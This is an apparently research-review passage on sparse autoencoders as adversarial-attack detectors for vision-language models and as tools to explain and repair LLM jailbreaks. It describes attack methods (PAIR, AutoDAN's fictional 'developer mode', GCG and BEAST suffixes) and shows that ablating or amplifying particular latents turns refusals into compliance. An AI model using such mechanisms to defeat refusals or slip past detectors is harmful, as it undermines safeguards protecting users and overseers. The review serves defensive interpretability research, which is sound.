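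In a preliminary study of CLIP, Stevinson and colleagues took 10,000 images and a successfully attacked version of each, with an L-infinity budget of 0.02. They replaced the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let CLIP finish classifying the image. If the latents had failed to capture the attack, CLIP would have classified the attacked images correctly. It did so for only 1–2% of them at layers 2, 5 and 8. At layer 11 it did so for 11%, but the reconstruction also made CLIP misclassify 14% of the clean images. The latents therefore carry most of what makes the attack succeed. The study also plotted how the active latents differ between clean, attacked and randomly noised images, but Stevinson and colleagues present those plots as a starting point for later work and draw no firm conclusions from them.

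### How SAEgis scores an image

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduced SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Its developers trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model, using 500,000 samples and no attacked images. These TopK autoencoders allow 64 active latents on each image token, which represents a small area of the picture. An attack can't raise that number, so SAEgis checks for particular latents that attacks tend to activate.

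The first step gives every latent i a score on every image x:

scoreᵢ(x) = (highest activation of i on any image token) × ln(1 + number of image tokens on which i is active)

The logarithm stops a latent that is weakly active across the whole picture from outweighing one that is strongly active in a small area. SAEgis then takes a difference of means, much like the rankings that researchers use to trace other failures:

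attack scoreᵢ = (mean of scoreᵢ on attacked images) − (mean of scoreᵢ on clean images)

The developers calculated these means from 100 attacked and 800 clean images and kept the 256 latents with the highest attack scores. To test a new image, SAEgis counts how many of the 256 are active on each token and averages over the set T of image tokens:

N(x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (number of the 256 latents active on token t)

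The detector flags an image if N(x) is above a threshold. The developers set the threshold on another 100 clean images so that about 2% of them exceed it. Setting the threshold requires no attacked images, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance what attacks a deployed model will face.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose an attacked image has four tokens, the detector can use only three of four latents, and all attacked images give the same scores.

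| Latent | Activation on the four tokens | Score | Mean score on clean images | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| B | 3.0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.08 | 1.90 | 0.18 |
| C | 0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 1.32 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| D | 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Latent B has the highest score on the attacked image, but it scores almost as highly on clean images, perhaps because it responds to something common like fur. The detector therefore keeps A, C and D. A is active on four tokens, C on two and D on three, so N(x) = (4 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2.25. If only 2% of clean images have an N above 1.5, the threshold is 1.5 and SAEgis flags the image. SAEgis uses the strength of each activation to choose the latents, but not to calculate N(x).

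### Do latents detect attacks better than raw activations?

The developers tested SAEgis on two general image datasets, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and one medical dataset. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. They created the attacks with SSA-CWA, a method from 2023, and two stronger methods from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. All three methods develop a perturbation on other models and rely on it transferring to the target model.

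One baseline for SAEgis is a dense detector, which averages the raw activations of clean images and, separately, of attacked images, then measures which average a new image resembles more. SAEgis and the dense detector each have an ensemble version that combines two layers of the image encoder with the projection layer that passes its output to the language model. Another baseline, PIP, trains a classifier on the model's attention patterns.

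The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that were attacked) with recall (the share of attacked images the detector flagged). The last column gives the change in F1 when the developers chose the latents, or trained the rival detector, on SSA-CWA and then tested on one of the newer attacks.

| Detector | Same collection and attack | New image collection | Change on a new attack |
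|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, projection layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | −40.9 |
| Dense, ensemble | 98.0 | 82.2 | +0.4 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | −4.7 |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | −36.3 |
| SAEgis, ensemble | 97.3 | 94.4 | +0.1 |

The sparse latents in SAEgis improve detection on new kinds of images, where its ensemble scores 94.4 and the dense ensemble, which uses raw activations, scores 82.2. The two ensembles detect new attacks equally well, and the latents offer no advantage when the test images and attacks resemble those used to set up the detector.

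The dense ensemble lost precision there because it flagged too many clean images, while its recall stayed at 99.9%. The worst result came when the developers set up the detectors on medical images and tested them on general photographs with FOA-Attack. The reported precision and recall imply that the dense ensemble flagged 96 of the 100 clean photographs. SAEgis flagged about 16, which is still eight times its target.

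Part of this gap may come from the thresholds. The developers set each threshold on clean images from the original collection, but a user who moved to a new kind of image could reset it using clean examples of that kind. F1 at a fixed threshold doesn't show how well the dense ensemble would do after the threshold was reset. The choice of layers may also have favoured SAEgis. The developers picked three layers by testing SAEgis at nine places in the model, then used the same three for the dense baseline, which might have done better with others. Those tests used FOA-Attack and the move from NIPS17 to medical images, a setting that also appears in the final results.

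The scores also depend on half of the test images being attacked. If one image in a thousand were attacked, a detector with perfect recall and a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about 20 false alarms for every real attack. SAEgis could still help choose which images to examine further, but an operator couldn't simply block everything it flagged.

### Where SAEgis fails

Some failures occur because clean images from a new collection activate the selected latents more or less often than the original clean images did. When the developers chose latents using SSA-CWA on LLaVA images, clean medical images activated more of them than expected, and the projection-layer version wrongly flagged about 41 of 100. When they chose latents using M-Attack on the same collection, clean medical images activated fewer, so the threshold was too high and SAEgis missed a third of the attacks. A new threshold could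 help in both cases.

With latents chosen for SSA-CWA, the projection-layer version caught only 35% of M-Attack images from NIPS17, and the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. A version using the first layer of the image-processing part caught 91% of the same attacks. The developers suggest that different attacks leave similar fine textures, which early layers represent, but change the overall content, which the projection layer represents, in different ways. The selected latents support this explanation, since many of those chosen in the first layer were the same for all three attacks, but the overlap between SSA-CWA and the two newer attacks shrank in deeper layers.

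M-Attack and FOA-Attack had nearly identical latents in the first layer and shared most latents in deeper layers. The two tests on new attacks are therefore nearly the same test, and they provide little evidence about how well SAEgis would detect a very different kind of attack. Adding the projection layer to the two earlier layers still helped, raising F1 from 87.7 to 93.7 on medical images attacked with M-Attack.

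The signal also seems to be spread over many latents rather than held in one, since recall became stable only when SAEgis used at least 128. But finding useful latents took few examples. With ten attacked images and 800 clean ones, the projection-layer version reached an F1 of about 80 on a new collection.

Reconstruction error was lower in adversarially trained networks, but the SAEgis paper found that it barely differed between clean and attacked images, which makes it useless as a warning signal. An autoencoder trained without attacks can apparently reconstruct attacked activations about as well as clean ones. This agrees with the CLIP experiment, in which the attack survived reconstruction. It also fits the idea that attacks combine familiar features in unusual ways, although the similar error could have other causes.

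### Recognising unfamiliar images

Attacked images are one kind of input that differs from a network's training data. Out-of-distribution detection is the general problem of recognising such inputs. A typical test gives an ImageNet classifier an image of a plant or animal that belongs to none of its 1,000 classes and checks whether the detector flags it.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference, used latents for this. They decomposed the activation that a vision transformer uses for its final classification into 7,680 latents, with at most 128 active. For each class, they averaged the latents over the training images to get a typical profile. To score a new image, they take the 15% of latents that are most active in the profile of its predicted class. They rescale the image's activations and the profile's so that each set adds up to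 1, then calculate the divergence between them:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is latent i's share in the image and qᵢ is its share in the profile. If a profile has two latents with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, an image with the same shares has a D of 0, and one with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 has a D of 0.22. A high D suggests that the image doesn't belong to the predicted class.

Oh and colleagues also found that unfamiliar images the classifier mislabelled "plant pot" activated the latents typical of plant pots, while latents typical of an unrelated class were almost inactive. The plant-pot latents were less active than on real plant pots, and their activity was more evenly spread. Activation of these latents plausibly explains why the classifier chose that label, but Oh and colleagues did not ablate them to confirm it.

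*Sparsity as a Key* measures the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones, so lower is better. Its latent-based detector accepted 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for the best of the twelve established methods in the main comparison. The conference abstract calls such results state of the art, but in the paper's supplementary figures, MDS++, a newer method that uses raw activations, accepted an average of 39.5%. With a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the latent-based detector accepted 45.4%, compared with 40.2% for the best method. As with SAEgis on familiar images, the latents are competitive with raw activations but not clearly better.

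Unfamiliar images that closely resemble a known class are the hardest to reject, and the detector accepted 65% of them. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026), by two of the same researchers, reports that these images activate the latents of their predicted class much as ordinary images do. It also reports that two images of the same class share few active latents, with an average overlap of about 0.09 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. A class profile is therefore a stable average over images whose active latents differ widely.

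Shin and Kim use the latents' directions and ignore their activations on the new image. For each class, they take the directions of the 16 most active latents and measure how far the image's raw activation lies from the class average along those directions. Adding this measurement to each of 18 existing detectors on seven networks improved the detection of similar-looking images in all 126 combinations, while using 16 randomly chosen latents gave almost no improvement. The autoencoder found useful directions, but Shin and Kim don't claim that people can interpret them.

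In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) describe SAID, a detector that compares an image's latents in several layers with the average for its predicted class in each layer. Earlier layers worked better for images with blur, noise and similar damage, while the last layer worked better for some unfamiliar objects. SAEgis's developers found a similar pattern for fine textures and overall content.

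Karmacharya and colleagues also labelled SAID's latents automatically and asked GPT-5.5 whether the most active latents' labels fitted each image. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often, especially in later layers. The researchers advise reading this pattern "diagnostically rather than causally", because a mismatch in a late layer may have started in an earlier one. The same caution applies to the extra latents that Gorton and Lewis found at the last stage of their network.

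These three studies tested unfamiliar images but not adversarial ones. An attacker could try to make an altered image match the profile of the wrong class.

### Does detecting an attack explain it?

A detector only needs a reliable sign that an attack has occurred. Explaining why the attack works requires identifying what changed the model's answer, which may be unrelated to that sign. The SAEgis paper does not test whether ablating its 256 latents on attacked images restores the correct description, or whether amplifying them on clean images produces the error. It also does not report what the latents respond to.

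Many of the selected latents were the same for general and medical images, which makes them good for detection but less promising as explanations. A latent that is active on almost every attacked image can't, on its own, explain why the model describes one picture as a dog and another as a car. The increase Gorton and Lewis found under PGD is closer to an explanation because a theory of why attacks succeed predicted it. To test that theory further, they could ablate the roughly 225 extra latents and check whether the classifier returned to the right class.

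A detector may also respond to harmless changes. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They placed an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to disrupt the robot's actions, in the camera's view and then removed it. Several latents switched on and off with the patch. However, they detected patches with a linear probe on the raw activations rather than with these latents. The probe caught 82–85% of the frames containing a patch and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of the others.

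Horiba and colleagues also tested the probe on patches not designed as attacks. It flagged only 2–6% of frames with a plain black or white patch but every frame with a patch of random noise. The probe had apparently learned to recognise busy textures instead of whatever disrupts the robot. SAEgis could make the same mistake, since its most reliable single layer against new attacks is an early one that mainly represents textures. Its developers did not test it on clean images with added noise, blur or compression.

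The SAEgis experiments do not include an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and tries to fool the model while keeping N(x) below the threshold. The three attack methods tested are not designed to avoid the selected latents, so the high F1 scores apply only to attackers who are unaware of the detector or ignore it.

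## What do sparse latents show about why jailbreaks succeed?

To explain why a jailbreak succeeds, researchers first have to find out what normally makes a language model refuse. They can then compare the refused request with the jailbroken version to see which latents activate differently. One of the two main explanations they have proposed is that a jailbreak suppresses latents that would have led to refusal. The other is that the model computes its answer by a different route, whether or not those latents are active.

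### From one refusal direction to many latents

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues subtracted a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the resulting single direction was highly effective for steering the model towards or away from refusal. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues traced such directions to a minority of the models' components.

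*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers and found that one small model's refusal direction was a sum of latents for hedging, apology, politeness and official language. Only one of these latents, which promotes the opening word "as", accounted for the direction's causal effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses latents to separate what refusals of different kinds of request share from what is specific to one kind.

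Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched two chat models for the latents that refusal depends on. They started with latents whose directions were close to the refusal direction. For each of 861 harmful requests, they looked for a smaller set whose ablation made the model comply. Many of the latents in these sets were inactive on the requests.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
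|---|---|---|
| Latents in the sets, over all requests | 2,538 | 110 |
| Of these, inactive on the requests | 1,656 | 77 |
| Requests answered after ablating the full sets | about 284 | about 603 |
| Requests answered after ablating only the active latents | 103 | 372 |

The ablation was much less effective when it left out inactive latents, even though ablating an inactive latent should do nothing. Prakash and colleagues conclude that some latents stay dormant until others are ablated. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal latents add up to at least 1. Latent A contributes 1.2, and latent B is off but rises to 1.1 if A is ablated. Ablating either one alone leaves the refusal in place, so testing latents one at a time would miss both. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active latents produced jailbreaks on only five requests in Gemma and none in Llama.

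The dormant latents may not all be a reserve mechanism for refusing. In Llama, 74% of them became active on chat-format tokens after the ablation, and about 97% of those were active on the marker that begins every prompt. The model processes that marker before the request, so activity there can't depend on whether the request is harmful. This activity may be a side effect of the ablation, although it can still influence later tokens. The latents' labels don't make their role clear, since many describe punctuation or programming. When Prakash and colleagues assigned latents to categories of harm based on their activations, the results matched human judgements only 13% of the time.

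### Silenced latents

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compared harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. The 25 latents it ranked highest in Llama 3.1 8B were all less active with the jailbreak, and only six were active on any of the jailbroken training prompts. A list of the latents active on those prompts would therefore miss the other 19.

Swain and Dutta designed a score called counterfactual activation potential (CAP) to find latents of this kind. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one processing block in a layer from its input instead of reconstructing an activation.

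The score is based on the idea that a latent can be off either because it is unrelated to the prompt or because another latent suppresses it. Suppose a refusal latent switches on when its input exceeds 0.5, and a harmful request gives it an input of 1.5. Retelling the request as fiction activates a "story" latent at strength 3, and each unit of that activation lowers the refusal latent's input by 0.4. The input is now 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the refusal latent stays off. Its activation alone can't distinguish it from a latent unrelated to the request.

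CAP multiplies three quantities:

CAP = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

Drive is the dot product of the latent's encoder direction with the model's activation. Suppression is the sum of the negative contributions from other active latents, which is 1.2 in the example. Criticality is the share of refused requests that the model answers when the latent is ablated, counting only requests on which the latent is active. The z means that drive and suppression are measured in standard deviations above or below the average for the model's other refusal latents. One latent in Qwen3-8B had a drive of 1.25, a suppression of 1.08 and a criticality of 0.538, which gives a CAP of 0.73.

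Swain and Dutta ran about 86,000 prompts through five models with up to 8 billion parameters and selected 50 candidate latents in each. For 78–100% of the candidates in each model, ablating that latent alone turned at least one refusal into compliance. Ablating the most critical latent did this for 82.5% of the requests tested. Candidates had to be active on at least ten refused requests, so the method can find latents that a jailbreak deactivates but not ones that never activate.

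They then used PAIR, an automated attack that rewords a refused request until the model complies, and compared each request with its successful rewrite. Of the 30 latents they list in three chat models, 20 were less active on the rewrites, and suppression rose for 19 of those 20. In the most extreme case, suppression quadrupled and activation fell by 80%, but most of the declines were much smaller.

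These comparisons include only rewrites that succeeded. On Gemma 2 2B, PAIR succeeded in 182 of 503 attempts, and the 321 failures would have made a useful control. If suppression rose just as much in the failures, it would not explain why the successful rewrites worked. This may be the case, because suppression rose for all ten latents tested in that model but only three became less active. Longer and more elaborate prompts may raise suppression in general.

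A more direct test left the prompt alone and amplified the latents that suppress a given refusal latent.

| Intervention on a refused request | Change in the refusal latent | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors doubled | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors multiplied by 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active latents multiplied by 8 | −6% | 5% |

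This is good evidence that suppression can cause compliance, but it also suggests that weakening one latent rarely explains a jailbreak fully. The jailbreaks in the three chat models raised suppression at most fourfold, and a fourfold increase produced compliance in only 18% of cases. Real jailbreaks may succeed by weakening several refusal latents together.

Restoring a single latent to its original activation brought back refusal in only 27 of the 182 jailbroken prompts on Gemma 2 2B. Swain and Dutta take this as a sign that refusal depends on several latents at once. But only three of the ten latents tested had lost activation, and restoring those brought back refusal in 10–25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from lowering a latent that the jailbreak had made more active, which doesn't fit the suppression account.

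The CAP score has two problems. The activation used to calculate drive already includes the effect of the suppressors, so drive in the example would be 0.3 instead of 1.5. The score is also positive when drive and suppression are both negative, because it multiplies them. In Gemma 3 4B, the three latents that lost the most activation had below-average drive and below-average suppression, whereas a high CAP should mean that both are above average. The experiments on suppressors are therefore more convincing than the CAP ranking.

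### A different route through the network

An attribution graph is a map of how a model's latents influence one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the standard construction. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens. Researchers hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model at the values they have on that prompt, which makes the rest linear. The influence of node s on node t is then

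A(s→t) = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

A latent that is off has an activation of zero and no outgoing influence, so it doesn't appear in the graph.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared such graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model. Each pair contained a harmless request and an attack. For each pair, they measured the overall difference between the two graphs, how many latents the attack suppressed, how many it newly activated, and a quantity they call path rerouting.

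The rerouting score is the average relative change in weight across the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. A path's weight is the product of the influences along it, so a path with influences of 0.5 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.2. If the attack reduces the first influence to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.04, a relative change of 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

| Measure | Correlation with attack success | 95% interval | p-value |
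|---|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |
| Overall graph difference | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Newly active latents | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Suppressed latents | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks go around the model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off. However, only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the correlation behind this conclusion depends heavily on those four prompts. They also state that only the interval for rerouting excludes zero, but two others do too, despite having large p-values. This conflict between the intervals and the p-values suggests that the sample is too small for the intervals to be reliable.

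All four successful jailbreaks were among 11 prompts that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. In that group, the four successes had rerouting scores of at least 0.88, and the seven failures had scores of at most 0.67. If the score were unrelated to success, the successes would have the four highest scores once in 330 times. However, the researchers chose the group after seeing the outcomes and added one of the successes by hand, which weakens this evidence.

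They also tried 500 pairs in which the harmless and harmful topics were unrelated. Forty-two attacks succeeded, but the rerouting score was zero for all 500 pairs because the two graphs in each pair had no matching paths to compare. The larger sample therefore doesn't test the finding, and the measure works only when the attack stays close in meaning to the harmless prompt.

The design can't rule out the suppression account either. A request for a cake recipe shouldn't activate a model's refusal latents, so an attack can't suppress them relative to that baseline. The count of suppressed latents was zero for 23 of the 30 pairs. Swain and Dutta used the appropriate baseline for this question by comparing a jailbreak with the refused version of the same request.

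A high score also doesn't prove that the computation used new paths, because the score covers only the original ones. A path that disappears entirely counts as 1. Three of the four successes had an average above 1, which is possible only if some of the original paths more than doubled in weight or reversed their effect.

The graphs cover at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers, and their latents capture little of what those layers compute. Error nodes stand for everything the latents fail to reconstruct. The divergence between the reconstructed model's predictions and the real model's was 0.001 with the error nodes and 47 without them. Much of the computation that produces a jailbreak may therefore lie outside the named latents.

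In their one causal test, Wagle and colleagues ablated the three latents that each of the four successful attacks had newly activated most strongly. This did not restore refusal in any of them, which contradicts the abstract's claim that targeted interventions improved robustness. Wagle and colleagues did not intervene on the paths, so their evidence for rerouting is only correlational. Thirty pairs on one old model are enough to suggest a hypothesis about attacks that shift topic, but too few to establish how jailbreaks work in general.

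### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Both accounts look for a pattern common to many jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead ask what made a single jailbreak work. Their method, LOCA, takes a refused request and a successful jailbreak of it, then searches for the fewest changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that would make it refuse again.

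In each change, LOCA takes one token and replaces the jailbreak's value along one latent's direction with the value from the refused request. It chooses the change by estimating the effect of every option from gradients, as attribution does, then recalculates the estimates because one change can alter the effects of the others. LOCA aims to bring the model's prediction for the first token of its reply closer to its prediction when it refused.

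| Chat model | Eligible pairs | Average changes needed | Where in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | 6–8 | Early layers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 (140 used) | 9 | Layer 36 onwards |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | 12 | Layer 10 |

The caption of the paper's main figure gives a smaller sample of 50 jailbreaks. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed to produce a refusal even after 20 changes. They average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at the start. Versions of LOCA with the same limitations also did worse, so LOCA's advantage probably comes from treating tokens separately and updating the estimates.

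The first token is only a rough sign of refusal, because a jailbroken reply can begin with the same word as a refusal and then comply. This happened in 10% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs that Kumar and Ahuja examined. They also graded complete replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA again did better than the two other methods.

In one detailed case, AutoDAN, another automated attack, framed a request about illegal weapons as part of a fictional "developer mode". Two changes in layer 11 of Llama produced a refusal. The first strengthened a latent that is normally active after harmful requests, and the second weakened one that is active after requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja interpret this to mean that the jailbreak both suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming task. This fits the suppression account but adds a second cause,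 which a search only for suppressed latents would miss.

The same jailbreak was harder to explain in layer 3. Getting the model to refuse took five changes there, involving latents for newsletters, chemical companies and text with no clear pattern. The last change strengthened a latent for generally harmless questions, yet it completed the refusal. Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misunderstood that latent.

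Interference is one possible reason for the confusing labels. LOCA changes how far an activation extends along a latent's direction, and overlapping features also affect that value. A change along the "newsletter" direction may therefore have little to do with newsletters, and the latent may not be active on either prompt.

A change can also make a model refuse without undoing what the jailbreak did. LOCA matches each token of the jailbreak to a token of the refused request, which supplies its new value. Matching tokens at random worked about as well as matching them by position or similarity. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may succeed by adding that general signal in a few influential places rather than by undoing the jailbreak's effect. Applying the same changes to a harmless prompt would help to tell which, because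 a change that makes the model refuse anything explains little about a particular jailbreak.

In *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026) try to locate vulnerability by starting from the harmful words in a request. They identified groups of latents active on the relevant words in 265 prompts from a safety dataset, covering 14 kinds of harm. They then amplified three latents at a time in Gemma 2 2B and asked another language model to rate how harmful the replies were, from 1 to 5.

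The amplified reply was more harmful than the ordinary one in 17.4% of 10,306 trials. Amplifying the same latents on harmless rewrites of the prompts made the reply more harmful in 6.0% of trials. The effect was largest in layers 14 to 25, and using only the most relevant word worked about as well as using all of them. Of the replies that were harmless without amplification, 4.8% rose to a rating of 4 or 5.

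Das and colleagues also compared their method with an attack on the latents of one fixed layer. That attack produced 26 replies with the maximum rating, compared with 17 for theirs. The counts aren't directly comparable. The fixed-layer attack ran on all 265 prompts, while the new method ran only where it could find a suitable group of latents. But the total of 17 uses the best of three grouping methods for each kind of harm, which favours the new method.

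Das and colleagues did not include a control with random latents, so some of the 17.4% could come from disturbing the model in any way. The labels don't rule this out, since one group that strongly increased harm on a prompt about financial crime had labels for weather forecasts, graphics programming and mathematical scales. The experiments also used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which lacks the later training that teaches a chat model to refuse, and the method had little effect on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The results show which latents can make replies more harmful, but they don't show what a jailbreak changes, because the study did not compare refused requests with successful jailbreaks.

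### Do different jailbreaks work for different reasons?

The best evidence that they do comes from probes on raw activations. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained classifiers to predict from a prompt's activations whether the attempt would succeed. When the test prompts came from attack methods seen in training, accuracy was above 80% on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two. On a method left out of training, accuracy averaged less than 70% for most models and often fell below chance. A Mistral model with little safety training was the exception.

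Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different mechanisms. Their result is consistent with that, but a classifier that had learned to recognise the style of attacks that usually work would also do well on familiar methods and badly on new ones, even if all the attacks had the same internal cause.

Swain and Dutta report that in Gemma 3 4B, the latent whose ablation removed the most refusals was 16% more active on PAIR's successful rewrites. The attack therefore succeeded without suppressing the latent that refusal depended on most. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which models still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks, and other work which found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. An attack could therefore stop a model from recognising harm, or stop that recognition from leading to refusal.

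LOCA could test this idea, because it produces a separate explanation for each jailbreak and its test prompts come from the collection of 35 attack methods. If each method had its own mechanism, the latents in these explanations should be similar within a method and differ between methods. Kumar and Ahuja interpret only one case in detail and do not make this comparison.

No diagnosis based on latents has predicted whether an unfamiliar prompt would succeed. LOCA needs a jailbreak that has already worked. Wagle and colleagues found their dividing line for rerouting after seeing which attacks succeeded, and their 500 extra pairs gave no usable scores. Swain and Dutta repeated their search on a second dataset and found many of the same latents. For Gemma 3 4B, 33 of the 39 latents found in the second dataset had also been found in the first. They also trained a classifier on the CAP measurements,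 but it separates harmless requests from refused ones rather than successful jailbreaks from failed ones. A proper test would select the latents using some attack methods, then predict which prompts from another method will succeed before the model replies. It would also check whether these predictions beat those of a probe on raw activations.

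## Do repairs based on sparse latents make models more robust?

If a diagnosis correctly identifies a few latents as the cause of a failure, changing them should remove the failure without harming the model's other abilities, as happened when Marks and colleagues ablated the gender-related latents in their classifier. But a repair can also work when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a model complies when some internal score is above zero. A harmful request scores −2, and an attacker's carefully chosen text raises the score to 0.3. Lowering the score by 0.5 restores the refusal, and random noise of that size often works as well as changing a meaningful latent.

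A repair can also look successful because it damages the model so badly that the model writes nonsense instead of usable harmful instructions, or because the attack used in the test was weak.

### Passing activations through an autoencoder

The simplest repair inserts a pretrained autoencoder into the model without selecting any latents. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) did this at one middle layer of each of six language models, leaving the models' weights unchanged. Later layers received the copy h′ instead of the activation h, so they lost whatever was in the reconstruction error.

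The researchers then attacked each model with about 218 harmful requests, using two methods that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request. GCG uses gradients to choose the tokens, while BEAST searches for them using the model's output probabilities. When the attacker optimised each suffix on the model under test, including its autoencoder, the autoencoder cut GCG's median success rate from 55.0% to 19.05% and BEAST's from 19.35% to 9.7%.

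The table lists success rates for GCG and for the same requests without a suffix. Its GCG medians, 53.2% and 20.0%, differ slightly from the headline figures.

| Model | No suffix, original (%) | No suffix, with autoencoder (%) | GCG, original (%) | GCG, with autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 41.5 |
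| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 16.1 |

### Were the attacks strong enough?

In three of the six models with an autoencoder, the GCG suffix worked no better than no suffix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the suffix lowered the success rate from 26.1% to 14.2%, so the attack clearly had not found the model's weakest point. If the attacker used whichever option worked better on each model, the median success rate with the autoencoder would be 25.0% instead of 20.0%, still less than half the rate for the original models.

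BEAST's failure against the autoencoder is even less informative, because its average success rate on the original models was 20.4%, lower than the 30.9% for the requests alone.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence does not work by hiding gradients, because gradients can pass through the autoencoder. But an inactive latent passes no gradient back, so the attacker can't tell from the gradient whether switching that latent on would help. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem when they attacked sparse toy networks. Saiyed and colleagues also found that GCG ended with a 31% higher loss on Llama 3.1 8B when the autoencoder was present, and that its gradients changed much less from step to step. Either a more robust model or a search that gets stuck would produce these results.

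Running the attack for longer would help distinguish the two. Saiyed and colleagues increased GCG from 500 to 1,500 steps on 50 requests, but they report only how well the suffixes transferred between the versions with and without the autoencoder, not how well suffixes optimised on a defended model worked on that same model. The extra steps did not make suffixes optimised on the original models more effective against the defended ones. For suffixes optimised on the defended Llama model, they raised the success rate against the original from 24% to 64%.

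### Would any bottleneck do as well?

The protection weakened as L0, the number of active latents, rose. For Gemma 2 9B, suffixes optimised on the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an L0 of 11, 14.4% with 68 and 21.2% with 310. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar but much smaller trend, from 0.5% to 2.3%. Saiyed and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity restricts what an attack can do. However, an autoencoder with fewer active latents usually reconstructs the model's activations less accurately, and this error could also explain the trend. The attackers in these tests also did not know about the autoencoder.

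The attack success rate also depended on the layer where the autoencoder was placed. In Gemma 2 9B, the same kind of attack succeeded 0.9% of the time with the autoencoder at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was zero at layer 7 and 59.6% at layer 23, where it was about the same as with no autoencoder. The choice of autoencoder can matter just as much. At layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, 22.5% of these attacks succeeded with one autoencoder and 0.5% with another.

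The effect on ordinary performance is hard to judge because Saiyed and colleagues did not run a standard test of knowledge or reasoning. To check for side effects, they measured how often the models answered harmful requests without a suffix. That rate fell from 30.9% to 16.0% on average, which could mean that the models became safer or less capable. It rose in Llama 3.1 8B, so the autoencoder may have damaged that model's ability to refuse. The loss of capability could be substantial, since GPT-4 predicted text much less well when Gao and colleagues replaced its internal activations with an autoencoder's copies.

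The choice of judge also affected the results. With the autoencoder, the average success rate of 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts fell from 23.2% to 16.0% when scored by one classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% when scored by another. The second drop is within the margin of error.

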